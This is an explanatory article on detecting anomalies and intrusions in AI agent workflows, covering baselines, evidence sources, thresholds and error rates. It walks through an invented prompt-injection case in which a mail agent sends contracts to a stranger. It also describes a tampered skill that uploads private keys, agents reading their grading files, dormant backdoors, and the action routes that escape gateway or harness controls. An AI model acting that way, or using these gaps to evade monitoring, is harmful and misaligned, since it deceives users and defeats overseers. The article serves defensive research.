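# Anomaly and Intrusion Detection for AI Agent Workflows: Baselines, False Alarms and Evasion

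## What is an anomaly detector for AI agents, and what should it catch?

An anomaly detector for AI agents is a program that compares the record of an agent's steps with a baseline, a description of normal behaviour, and raises an alert when the two differ too much. The idea comes from intrusion detection, an older branch of computer security. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents, which are violations of security policy or imminent threats of violation.

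For an agent, the events are the steps it takes. An agent here is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a command shell, and reading their results. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) traces the usual design to ReAct, an early framework in which the model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation. The action is normally a tool call, with a tool name and arguments. The observation is whatever the tool returns. The trace is the ordered record of these steps in one session.

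### A hijacked mail agent

Suppose an office worker asks a mail agent to summarise the day's unread messages. (The case is invented.) The trace has five steps.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail | Unread, today | Four messages |
| 2 | Read mail | All four | Their text, including instructions that a stranger has planted in one of them |
| 3 | Search mail | "Contracts" | Twelve messages |
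| 4 | Send mail | An outside address, contracts attached | Sent |
| 5 | Send mail | The user, with the summary | Sent |

The user wanted steps 1, 2 and 5, but steps 3 and 4 serve the stranger. The output of each call goes back into the model's context, so the stranger's text ends up beside the user's request, and the model may act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and a session is hijacked when the agent acts on the attacker's goal. The user may notice nothing, because the summary still arrives as usual.

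The contracts could only leave through a tool call, though. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, start from the premise that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so the record of its calls is a natural place to look for evidence.

### Three ways to detect trouble

*Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) divides intrusion detection into three approaches, which also fit AI agents fairly well.

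Misuse detection matches activity against signatures, the patterns of known attacks. For the mail agent, these could be phrases from earlier injections. The method is accurate on catalogued attacks but ineffective against new ones, because they have no signatures yet.

Specification-based detection starts from a written account of what the system may do. A rule might allow the mail agent to send messages only to addresses that the user has named. Step 4 breaks that rule even if nobody has seen such an attack before. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a monitor works at run time. The monitor suspends each proposed tool call, works out the state that the call would produce, and checks that state against the policy. It then lets the call run, or blocks it and returns feedback so that the agent can try something else. Detailed specifications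 take a long time to write, and looser ones let more attacks through. A general-purpose assistant is hard to specify because its users may ask for almost anything.

Anomaly detection measures departure from a baseline, which software usually learns from activity that contains no attacks. It can catch an attack that nobody has described, but it can also raise a false alarm when a system does something legitimate for the first time, which happens often. Its results also depend on which aspects of behaviour it records. If a detector keeps only tool names, the hijacked session appears as search, read, search, send, send, which could be an ordinary session. The detector misses the outside address that reveals the attack in step 4, because that address is in the arguments it discards.

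The approaches can be combined. Sekar and colleagues wrote state machines for network protocols by hand, then had software learn how often each transition normally occurs. Someone scanning a network for live machines sends packets to many addresses where no machine exists, and those packets time out. The system can detect the scan from the sudden rise in timeouts, without a rule written for scanning. On a 1999 test set from Lincoln Labs, it caught every attack within its scope, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day. The researchers acknowledged doubts about how realistic the data were.

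### From audit records to agent traces

Dorothy Denning gave anomaly detection its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that a person who exploits a system will use it abnormally, and that this will show up in the system's audit records, which log who did what to which file or program. In her model, software therefore keeps a statistical profile of each user's habits and compares new records with it.

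Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, turned from users to programs. A program that wants to open a file or start another program has to ask the operating system, and each such request is a system call. The group recorded the order of these calls and ignored their arguments. Their method slides a window along a normal trace and notes, for every call, which calls follow it at a distance of one, two or three places. Their worked example takes this sequence as normal:

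open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Suppose a new trace has *open* in fourth place instead of *mmap*. The notes contain no case of *open* three places after *open*, or two places after *read*. The change also creates two other pairs that are missing from the notes. An eight-call trace has 18 such pairs, so four mismatches give a rate of 22%.

For a fuller test, the group ran 112 varied messages through sendmail, a standard Unix mail program. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the database of normal pairs had only about 1,500 entries. The group then ran attacks and counted abnormal sequences, this time with a window of 11 calls. An exploit that appends text to a protected file scored 5.2%, four runs of a buffer overflow attack scored between 1.7% and 5.3%, and an attack through an outdated mail alias scored only 0.3%. A forwarding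 loop, in which two accounts endlessly pass the same message back and forth, scored 2.3% with no attacker involved, so any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also have flagged the loop.

Forrest and colleagues explained that the method works because the code of most programs is static. System calls therefore occur at fixed places, and an intruder who runs new code or forces a strange error disturbs their pattern. They expected to miss intrusions that don't change the pattern, such as someone working from another user's account. Two years later, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) added traces of programs in live use to the artificial ones.

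Later detectors model more than order. *ProvAgent* (2026) reviews work on provenance graphs, which show how the processes, files and connections on a machine affected one another. The anomaly detectors in this work learn what harmless graphs look like and flag departures.

An agent's trace resembles a system-call trace, with tool calls in place of system calls, but there is less reason to expect it to be regular. The model chooses each step based on what it has just read, rather than following fixed code, so two benign runs of the same task can differ. A hijacker also doesn't need to run new code, because a mail agent already searches and sends mail every day. Leaving out the calls' arguments was a tolerable simplification when monitoring sendmail, but with an agent it discards important information.

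Research on anomaly detection for AI agents is new. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with what enters the model, such as injected prompts, while 4.7% dealt with what agents do through their tools. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defence by almost four to one. By September 2026, Abbasi and colleagues had found only eleven works that propose or evaluate detectors over agent traces, using methods from hand-written rules to language models acting as judges, though they warn that their search may have missed some. Official guidance is older. NIST published its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* in 2007 and never completed the planned revision. It retired the 2012 draft and noted in July 2022 that the comments on it no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threats.

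### What a detector should catch

People want these detectors to catch much more than hijacks, which get most of the attention. In *SKYNET*, a detector for workflows with several cooperating agents, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sort what the detector should catch by whether anyone intends harm.

Besides the hijack itself, hostile anomalies include tool misuse, where a legitimate tool is used for a harmful end, and privilege abuse, where an agent acquires or exercises rights that its task does not give it. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, stresses that a successful call was not necessarily authorised, which is easy to miss in a log file. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when it uses its genuine authority on behalf of the wrong party. The mail agent was a confused deputy because it was allowed to send mail but did so for a stranger.

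Other problems involve no attacker. An agent may retry a failing call hundreds of times, or base a plan on a search result it made up. These runaway loops and planning failures cost money and can do damage, and they also show up in the trace.

An agent that exceeds its task is harder to classify. Suppose the mail agent writes its summary and then archives all the messages it has read. No outsider asked for this and every call succeeded, but the user didn't ask for it either. AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds signs that develop more slowly for monitors to track, including resource use outside expected bounds and gradual drift from an agent's role.

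Zhang and colleagues use one decision rule for all of this, reasoning that attacks and failures both depart from harmless behaviour. Nobody has to list the attacks in advance, but an alert gives little information about its cause. Somebody has to read the trace to find out whether to call an engineer for a runaway loop or an incident team for a hijack.

### Anomalous does not mean malicious

An alert records a departure from the baseline but not the intent behind it. Even a real violation may be innocent. NIST gives the example of a user who mistypes a system's address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. Or suppose the office worker hires a new accountant and asks the mail agent to send her the contracts. The agent searches for contracts and mails them to an outside address it has never used before, just as in steps 3 and 4 of the hijacked session. Only the user's request distinguishes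 the two sessions. A harmless trace that resembles an attack is called a hard negative, and a detector's test results depend heavily on how many hard negatives the test contains.

Brömme builds this caution into his proposed monitoring system. For each finding, the system reports which expectation failed and the evidence for it, lists the possible impact separately, and leaves open whether there was an attack. If the monitor could not clearly observe a required event, such as a human approval, the system records "unknown" rather than a violation. The proposal is an untested conceptual draft, so it is unclear how much these distinctions would help an analyst.

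It is also a mistake to assume that a normal trace is safe. If the stranger's planted text had told the mail agent to leave one message out of the summary, the agent would have made its usual calls in the usual order. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged all 200 traces in a collection of agent failures but only 82.7% of the 497 in ATBench, a broader safety benchmark. Indirect prompt injection was among the categories where the rate dropped, and they suggest that these executions look most like harmless work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in the model's weights activated by a trigger. Until the trigger appears there is no anomaly, and afterwards a monitor that does not know the trigger cannot tell the response from intended behaviour.

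### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors reduce a trace to a single number, the anomaly score. In Abbasi and colleagues' notation, the detector raises an alert when f(τ) ≥ θ, where τ is the trace, f(τ) is its score and θ is the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues trained only on harmless workflows and set the threshold θ so that fewer than 1% of those workflows would exceed it, accepting whatever catch rate resulted. Abbasi and colleagues had labelled attacks to train on. For their main results, they chose the θ that flags 80% of those attacks and accepted the false alarms that came with it.

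The counts below follow by arithmetic from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report for their largest test, which pools attacks and failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 722 | 86 | 808 |
| Harmless | 5 | 557 | 562 |
| Total | 727 | 643 | 1,370 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. Here it is measured over all anomalies, and the detector flagged 722 of 808, or 89.4%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags, here 5 of 562, or 0.9%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 722 of 727, or 99.3%.

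Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on prevalence, the share of sessions that are attacked. Anomalies make up 59% of this test, and the same detector would have much lower precision if attacks were rare. The harmless workflows also came from one collection and the anomalies from three others, so part of the separation may reflect differences between the collections.

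Unlike these three measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless trace. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

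For example, a detector might score three attacks 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless traces 5, 3, 2 and 1. The attack has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one attack and one harmless trace, so the AUROC is 0.92. With a threshold of 6, the detector catches two attacks and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 4, it catches all three attacks but also flags one harmless trace. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, and it would not change if harmless traces with the same spread of scores outnumbered the attacks by a thousand to one.

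## What can the detector see, and when does it decide?

The measures above start from a recorded trace, but somebody has to choose where to record it. A detector cannot score steps that are missing from the trace. Where the trace is recorded also affects whether the detector can stop an action or only report it afterwards.

### Sources of evidence

A tool gateway is a proxy that passes an agent's requests on to its tool servers. It receives each request in full, so its log would include the outside address and the attached contracts from the hijacked mail agent's request. The agent cannot edit this log, though anyone who controls the gateway can. The log is also a privacy problem because it records what people write and to whom. Actions that bypass the gateway, such as a script opening its own network connection, do not appear in the log.

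Application traces come from the software that runs the agent. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for these traces, stores each operation as a span, a timed entry with attributes. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span names the operation, such as executing a tool, and can include the model's name and the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed. The chat history, including tool-call arguments and results, is recorded only if a team opts in, and the conventions include a warning that it probably contains personal data. Retrieved documents are also opt-in under *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and a team that records them need only store an identifier and a relevance score for each. A default trace of the hijacked session could therefore lack both the planted text and the outside address.

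An attacker who compromises the application can alter these traces or omit events from them. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that even an unaltered trace is incomplete, because its smallest unit is one action. When the agent runs a script, the trace records a single command but not the files the script reads or the hosts it contacts.

Operating-system events, including system calls, fill much of that gap. A recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, captures them whether they come from the agent or from a script it started, and it does not rely on what the agent reports about itself. The events do not include message contents, so they would show the mail agent's computer connecting to a mail server but not who received the contracts. Omitting the contents is better for privacy, although the log may also cover other people's programs on the same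 machine.

When several agents share a task, the messages between them can show how a planted instruction travelled from the agent that read it to the agent that acted on it. Brömme requires at least three things before suggesting such a link: an identifiable untrusted source, evidence that its content reached the affected agent, and a path to the deviation that fits the timing. Even then, he treats the link as a hypothesis. A compromised agent can send false messages, and paraphrasing can hide an instruction from an exact-text search. Storing messages also raises similar privacy concerns to storing chat history, since agents pass on their users' material.

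The model's written reasoning can show why an agent chose a step, but it often repeats private material from the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that this reasoning has become a less dependable signal. Some providers also return the reasoning encrypted, so their customers can see the agent's actions but not its reasons for them.

### Reading the model's activations

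Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) read them just before each tool decision in GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, two models with public weights. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, then broke them into features people can inspect, using a network called a sparse autoencoder. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these features.

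One probe estimated whether the step required a tool. It was right on 75.3% of test steps with GPT-OSS and 71.4% with Gemma. The other sorted upcoming tool calls into low, medium and high risk, with 90.3% accuracy on GPT-OSS and 88.5% on Gemma. Most calls were low-risk, which inflates these accuracies. In the GPT-OSS test, 876 of 987 calls were low-risk, so a probe that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%. Probes on the raw activations did better on the same data, but they gave an operator less to inspect after a warning.

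The experiment used data from ordinary tool use, so it does not establish that probes can detect a hijack. It defined risk as the likely consequence of a call, and a user may well want a consequential call. An outsider can change activations by planting text but cannot edit them directly. A monitor could limit the loss of privacy by keeping only the probe's scores. Customers who reach a model through a provider's interface usually cannot read its activations.

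### When the evidence conflicts

Brömme recommends combining sources that do not fail in the same way. In his example, an agent reports that a tool call failed, but the gateway logged sending the call and the outside system logged receiving it. If the organisation's policy accepts those two records as sufficient, the monitor counts the call as made and reports the contradiction separately. Without such a policy, the result stays unknown. Two logs on the same compromised server would add little, because one intruder could falsify both.

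Brömme also warns that evidence can carry an attack on the monitor. A document that an agent is fully authorised to write can still contain instructions aimed at a language model that later analyses it. A one-way feed stops the agent from changing the monitor's settings but still delivers that text. Brömme would therefore deny the analysing model access to the baseline, the credentials and the stored findings. His design also assumes that no attacker controls both the baseline and every source of evidence. If one did, the monitor could offer no meaningful assurance.

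### Actions that no control checks

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which of them a control can check from different positions. The harness in the table is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls.

| Position of the control | Routes always checked, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
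| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The full request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Five routes escape every control outside the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness performs directly
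- requests to a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives more detail about calls the harness already checks, but it doesn't close any of these five gaps.

To test the analysis, the group replayed 15 fixed actions in each arrangement, without a language model, and compared the control's log with a separate kernel recording. The harness and gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes and access to credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, missed the seven tool calls and one network message. It checked the other seven actions and stopped one of them.

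Added together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, which supports the group's advice to combine layers. ActPlane's result also shows that a product can fall far short of the 13 routes in the table, because a kernel control checks only the events its developers have connected it to.

The replayed actions used four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the table is based on analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that an action passed through a control, which might still have made the wrong decision.

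### What AgentSpy recorded

AgentSpy runs each task in its own small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. An agent can load a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular job. In one of Bühler and colleagues' examples, someone has altered a citation-checking skill so that one of its scripts uploads the user's private keys before checking the citations. The agent's trace contains one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening a key file and then connecting to an unapproved host.

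The group tested fixed rules on these records, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules are specifications rather than a learned baseline, but an anomaly detector could use the same evidence. For each of five kinds of attack, the group ran the agent five times with an injected instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 injected runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. All four misses involved a backdoor that changed a setting inside the agent's permitted workspace, and the setting would do harm only if the agent used it later. The 32 runs without an attack produced no false alarms, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

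System-level records also reveal odd behaviour when no attacker is involved. Separately, the group examined 88 task-model combinations in which every run had passed its tests. Two reviewers found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, including cases where the agent had read the files used to grade it.

Such records may be regular enough to compare. The group scored how similar runs were, from 0 to 1, based on the commands, files and hosts they used. With one model, repeated runs of a task averaged 0.60, while sets that mixed in runs of a very different task averaged 0.30. Recording caused no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition, the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

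### Step, session, workflow or fleet

A detector also needs a unit to judge. In network monitoring, for example, the unit can be a packet or a flow. A monitor that inspects packets one at a time can find a known malicious string, but each packet in a large theft of data may look ordinary. A flow record groups the packets that pass between the same addresses and ports under one protocol, and stores their number, total size and duration, so an unusually large upload stands out. But flow records normally omit the packets' contents, and the totals are final only when the flow ends.

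An agent's step, like a packet, can look normal until the detector sees the rest of the session. Sending a message with an attachment is normal for a mail agent, but it looks stranger in a session where the user asked for a summary and the agent searched for contracts. A longer unit, such as a whole session, gives the detector more context, but the detector has to wait for the unit to finish before deciding.

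When several agents work together, even a full session may be too small a unit for detection. Brömme's unit is the whole process, including the people and outside systems involved. In his example, content from outside should go through a policy check, a risk assessment and a human approval before an agent makes a privileged tool call. Agent A reads a document with a suspected instruction to bypass the approval, then sends agent B a message. A privileged call follows, with no approval on record. If B made that call, its own session might show only a request from A and a call to a permitted tool.

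Brömme's monitor would summarise progress with the ratio C = M / D, where D is the number of required events due so far and M is the number of those observed. If the three checks are required before the call and the monitor has observed only the first two, C is 2/3. A verification that should follow the call is not due yet, so it does not lower the ratio. C would be 2/3 whether the approval was skipped or its logging failed, so the ratio alone does not show which happened. Zhang and colleagues' SKYNET also evaluates a whole workflow, which it represents as a graph.

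The largest unit is a fleet, meaning all the agents that an organisation runs. Suppose 200 mail agents each send a message to the same new address in one morning. Any one of them could be writing to a new accountant, but together they suggest a common cause, perhaps a planted message sent to all staff or just a new payroll company. To notice the pattern, somebody has to collect records from all 200 users in one place, which intrudes further on their privacy.

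### Tying activity to a short-lived agent

Sessions and larger units are useful only if the monitor can tell which records belong together. The users in Denning's model kept their accounts long enough for the system to build a profile of them, but an agent may exist for a single task. In Bühler and colleagues' tests, the median run lasted 103 seconds with the fastest model and 413 seconds with the slowest.

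OpenTelemetry requires an agent identifier only where one applies, and a conversation identifier only when one is available. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, is stricter. Its product requires a conversation identifier on every span, and each agent in a workflow should have a unique name. OpenTelemetry's conventions may also change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they were still in development and that version 1.41 added an operation for a whole workflow.

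Kernel events are harder to attribute because they contain no tool or session identifier. A job that an agent gives to the system's scheduler also runs later, outside the agent's process tree. AgentSpy largely avoids the problem by giving every run its own machine, but many agents may share a production server. Toyoda and colleagues matched tool calls using identifiers sent with each request. For actions that bypassed the control, they relied on targets they had fixed in advance, which a defender facing a real attack would not have.

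### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A control can hold a tool call until the detector decides. If the control blocks step 4 of the hijacked session, the contracts stay inside the company. But holding calls adds delay, and the detector has to decide without seeing the rest of the session.

Reviewing actions after they happen avoids the delay. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses logged sessions while the agents keep working, provided the customer records prompts and responses. By the time the service flags the mail agent, the stranger may already have the contracts, but the company can still revoke the agent's access and warn the people affected. Later review is more likely to limit harm that builds up gradually, such as the cost of a runaway loop.

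Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions from obligations. A monitor can tell from a single system call that an agent has broken a prohibition, for example by reading a private key, but it has to wait until the run is over to establish that the agent ignored its instructions. Blocking an attack also limits the evidence, because the later steps never happen. AgentSpy lets an attack finish inside its isolated machine so that each forbidden step can raise an alert. That suits an audit of a new skill, but it would be reckless with a live mailbox.

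An organisation can also hold only the consequential calls and review the rest. Tatsat and Shater propose using their risk probe this way, blocking high-risk calls, isolating them or sending them to a person for approval. In their GPT-OSS test, such a rule would have held 69 of 987 calls, including 20 that were not high-risk, and let 20 high-risk calls through.

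## How is an agent's normal behaviour defined?

A detector needs a baseline to compare its evidence with. An organisation can choose from five kinds or combine them.

| Baseline | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | Many attack-free sessions of that agent | Attacks that use familiar steps, and faults present from the start |
| Similar agents or users | Records of several agents or users that do the same work | Problems that affect the whole group |
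| The steps expected for the task | The user's request and a list of tools | An intruder who gives the agent new tasks |
| A declared role or policy | A current written account of the agent's job | Harmful actions that the role allows |
| A language model's untrained judgement | The request, the actions and meaningful tool names | Local circumstances the model knows nothing about |

### An agent's own history and its peers

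Baselines built from past activity support two main kinds of alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that monitors people and ordinary software using both. The first flags novelty, such as a program contacting an outside address for the first time. The second flags unusual volume, measured as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean. If a mail agent opens an average of 10 messages per session, with a standard deviation of 3, a session in which it opens 25 has a z-score of 5.

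In the hijacked session, the stranger's address would trigger a novelty alert, but so would the new accountant's. History also makes old faults look normal. Suppose somebody mistakenly gave a mail agent access to the payroll files on its first day, and it has read them ever since. This access matches the agent's own history, but comparing it with other mail agents would expose the mistake.

Salesforce, a business software company, compares each session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation, according to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a written summary of Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang's talk at the [un]prompted security conference in March 2026. The company is not allowed to inspect its customers' prompts, so its detector measures how much data an agent retrieves and how rarely agents access the fields involved. The team also tried scoring the complexity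 of database queries, expecting attackers to write complicated ones. They dropped the score because the agents write the queries, so it mostly reflected each agent's design.

Two months later, Huang presented a method that compares agents only with their peers. The abstract, *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Machine Learning Week, 2026), describes more than 30 behavioural features drawn from system logs. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar features, and agents that deviate from their peers may be misconfigured or compromised.

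Peers are a useful baseline for an agent's normal behaviour only if they do comparable work. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking outbound email for a customer-support agent but commits and commands for a coding agent, because generic thresholds would produce false alarms or missed detections. Even close peers differ for legitimate reasons. In *ProvAgent*, a language model compares each suspicious process or file with its most similar counterpart and is instructed not to treat a mismatch alone as an anomaly.

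### The steps a task should need

A baseline can also come from the user's request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a method in which a language model sees only the request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools. The model writes a plan that names the tools the task needs, any argument values the request settles, and any steps that must come first. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. The model writes the plan before the agent reads any messages, so a planted instruction cannot enlarge it. For the mail agent, the plan might allow sending mail only to the user, so step 4 would fail the check.

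Shavit tested this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while reading material that sometimes contains planted instructions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 45.7% of attacked runs on the 76 test tasks. Checking tools, arguments and order would have cut that to 3.3%, but would also have flagged 40.4% of harmless tasks. Checking only the list of tools would have let 10.2% of attacks succeed and flagged 16.2% of harmless tasks. Most of those false alarms were unavoidable with these plans, since about 15% of harmless runs needed a tool that the plan had omitted.

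Exempting calls that only read the user's own data helped, because an attacker usually gains nothing until the agent writes or sends something. With that exemption and no check on order, the method flagged 25.4% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks reach a harmful step. These figures come from GPT-4o, an older model, and rest on the assumption that an agent would not find another route after a blocked call. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the pilot could not test the method.

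Shavit also compared the plan with history as baselines. He joined AgentDojo's office tasks into sessions of about 51 calls for 12 simulated users. In some sessions, an injection hijacked one or two tasks. In others, a second user took over partway through, or the tasks shifted gradually towards another user's habits. The history baselines used tool frequencies, the variety of arguments and the timing of calls. The table gives the share of abnormal calls each baseline flagged at a 5% false-positive rate, where random guessing would also flag 5%.

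| Baseline | Hijack | Takeover | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task plan | 76.2% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Earlier calls in the same session | 11.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| The user's earlier sessions | 7.2% | 24.2% | 12.8% |

The plan fails to detect takeovers because it is based on whatever request arrives, so an intruder who asks for the contracts gets a plan that permits fetching them. The user's history has some chance of revealing a takeover, because the intruder's mix of tools may differ from the user's. The simulated users had overlapping tasks, so history might work better with richer records of real people.

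### Declared roles and untrained judgement

An agent's normal behaviour can be defined by its declared role, which exists before the agent has done anything. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by a security officer at the vendor Exabeam, gives the example of a finance agent. Access to accounting systems is normal for it, but access to personnel or software-development systems may be a risk. For groups of agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* similarly recommends comparing actual communication paths with the documented design.

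Somebody has to keep an agent's standing role up to date, and the role is usually broad. A mail agent's role includes sending mail, so it may not rule out sending contracts to a stranger. A standing role might still reveal some of the takeovers that a task plan misses, because a new request would not change the role. Shavit suggests this but did not test it.

A language model can also judge a trace without any training on that agent's behaviour. AlignmentCheck, the monitor that tests whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set, needs only the request and the actions. Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.930 for it on AgentDojo. That figure may be optimistic, since its developers at Meta had also evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo. Even with that AUROC, most of its alerts would be false if attacks were rare.

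The monitor relies partly on the meaning of tool names. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic traces, hiding the names lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765. It would therefore have less information about an agent whose tools had names like "function 12". It also can't account for facts missing from the trace, such as the company having just hired an accountant.

### From harmless scores to a threshold

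The detector scores each session against the baseline and flags those that score above a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to choose ε, the share of harmless sessions that the organisation is willing to flag, and take the (1 − ε) quantile of the scores of known harmless sessions, so that at most a share ε of them score higher. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes the usual precaution of splitting the harmless data, with one part used to build the baseline and the other to supply the scores.

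Suppose the score is simply the number of tool calls in a session, and a mail agent has completed 100 harmless sessions. (The counts are invented.)

| Tool calls | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20 | 30 | 25 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.05, the quantile is the 95th count in ascending order, which is 8. The detector therefore raises an alert for any session with 9 or more calls. It would have flagged four of these 100 sessions.

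Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, a study of email classifiers, use a version that accounts for sample size. For a new score s and n harmless scores, they compute

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and raise an alert when p ≤ ε. In the example, four harmless sessions had at least 9 calls, so a new session with 9 calls gets p = 5/101, or 0.0495, and just triggers an alert. A session with 8 calls gets p = 8/101, or 0.079, and does not. If new harmless sessions come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε.

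The smallest p this formula can give is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless sessions. The detector therefore needs at least 19 harmless sessions to raise any alert at a target of 5%, and at least 99 at a target of 1%.

Having just enough sessions is not much better, because a single session can set the threshold. With ε = 0.01, the mail agent's detector would flag only sessions with more than 20 calls, but without the one 20-call session, it would flag any session with more than 12.

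Suppose the 100 sessions represent the agent's behaviour well, but the security team has only a random 20 of them and sets a false-alarm target of 5%. The detector then flags only sessions with more calls than the largest count in the sample. The sample has a one-in-five chance of including the 20-call session, in which case the detector would flag none of the 100. There is also about a one-in-five chance that the largest count is 7 or lower, in which case it would flag at least seven sessions. The 5% limit holds on average across possible samples, but the team has only one. Bista and colleagues found that a single set of 100 examples could still exceed the target, and they recommend at least 1,000.

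More data doesn't help if the scores are too coarse. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it used only 11 different values across almost 40,000 emails. An ordinary threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate gave 4.0%. Their formula reduced that to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5% because there was no usable value in between. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of agent failures rather than attacks, had a worse case of this problem. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alerts, because successful traces had reached the highest risk level so often that flagging that level would have exceeded the limit.

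### Learning periods and new agents

A detector builds its first baseline during a learning period. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks. Rittinghouse and Huang told their audience to expect noisy alerts for about a new agent's first 14 days, and to warn analysts so they don't lose trust in the detector. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a reference page that draws on their talk, notes that no published study has established the best length for the learning period.

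The number of sessions probably matters more than the number of days. An agent that people use five times a day has completed only 70 sessions after 14 days, too few for any alert with a 1% target. An agent with 100 sessions a day reaches 1,000 on the tenth day. The number of days still matters for rare work. If an agent prepares a report at the end of each month, a two-week learning period may contain no example, and the first report will then look like an anomaly.

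Until an agent has enough history, the organisation needs another baseline. The agent's role and task plans are available from the first session, and data from older agents with the same job can serve as a peer baseline. In Salesforce's design, a new agent's user and organisation may already have a history. Bista and colleagues recommend that people review every case until there is enough data to set a threshold. That may be practical for a few sessions a day but not for thousands. Agents that exist for a single task never build up their own history, so they always depend on these substitutes.

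### Several normal ways of working

Many agents have more than one normal pattern. Suppose half of an agent's sessions are summaries with 4 tool calls and half are archiving jobs with 40. The mean is 22 calls and the standard deviation is 18. A session with 22 calls has a z-score of zero, although the agent has never had a session like it.

Separate baselines for summaries and archiving would solve this, but each would have only half the data. The order of steps can also vary. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), a medical agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The method therefore builds its baseline from short sequences of steps that stay the same across past runs.

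### Frozen and rolling baselines

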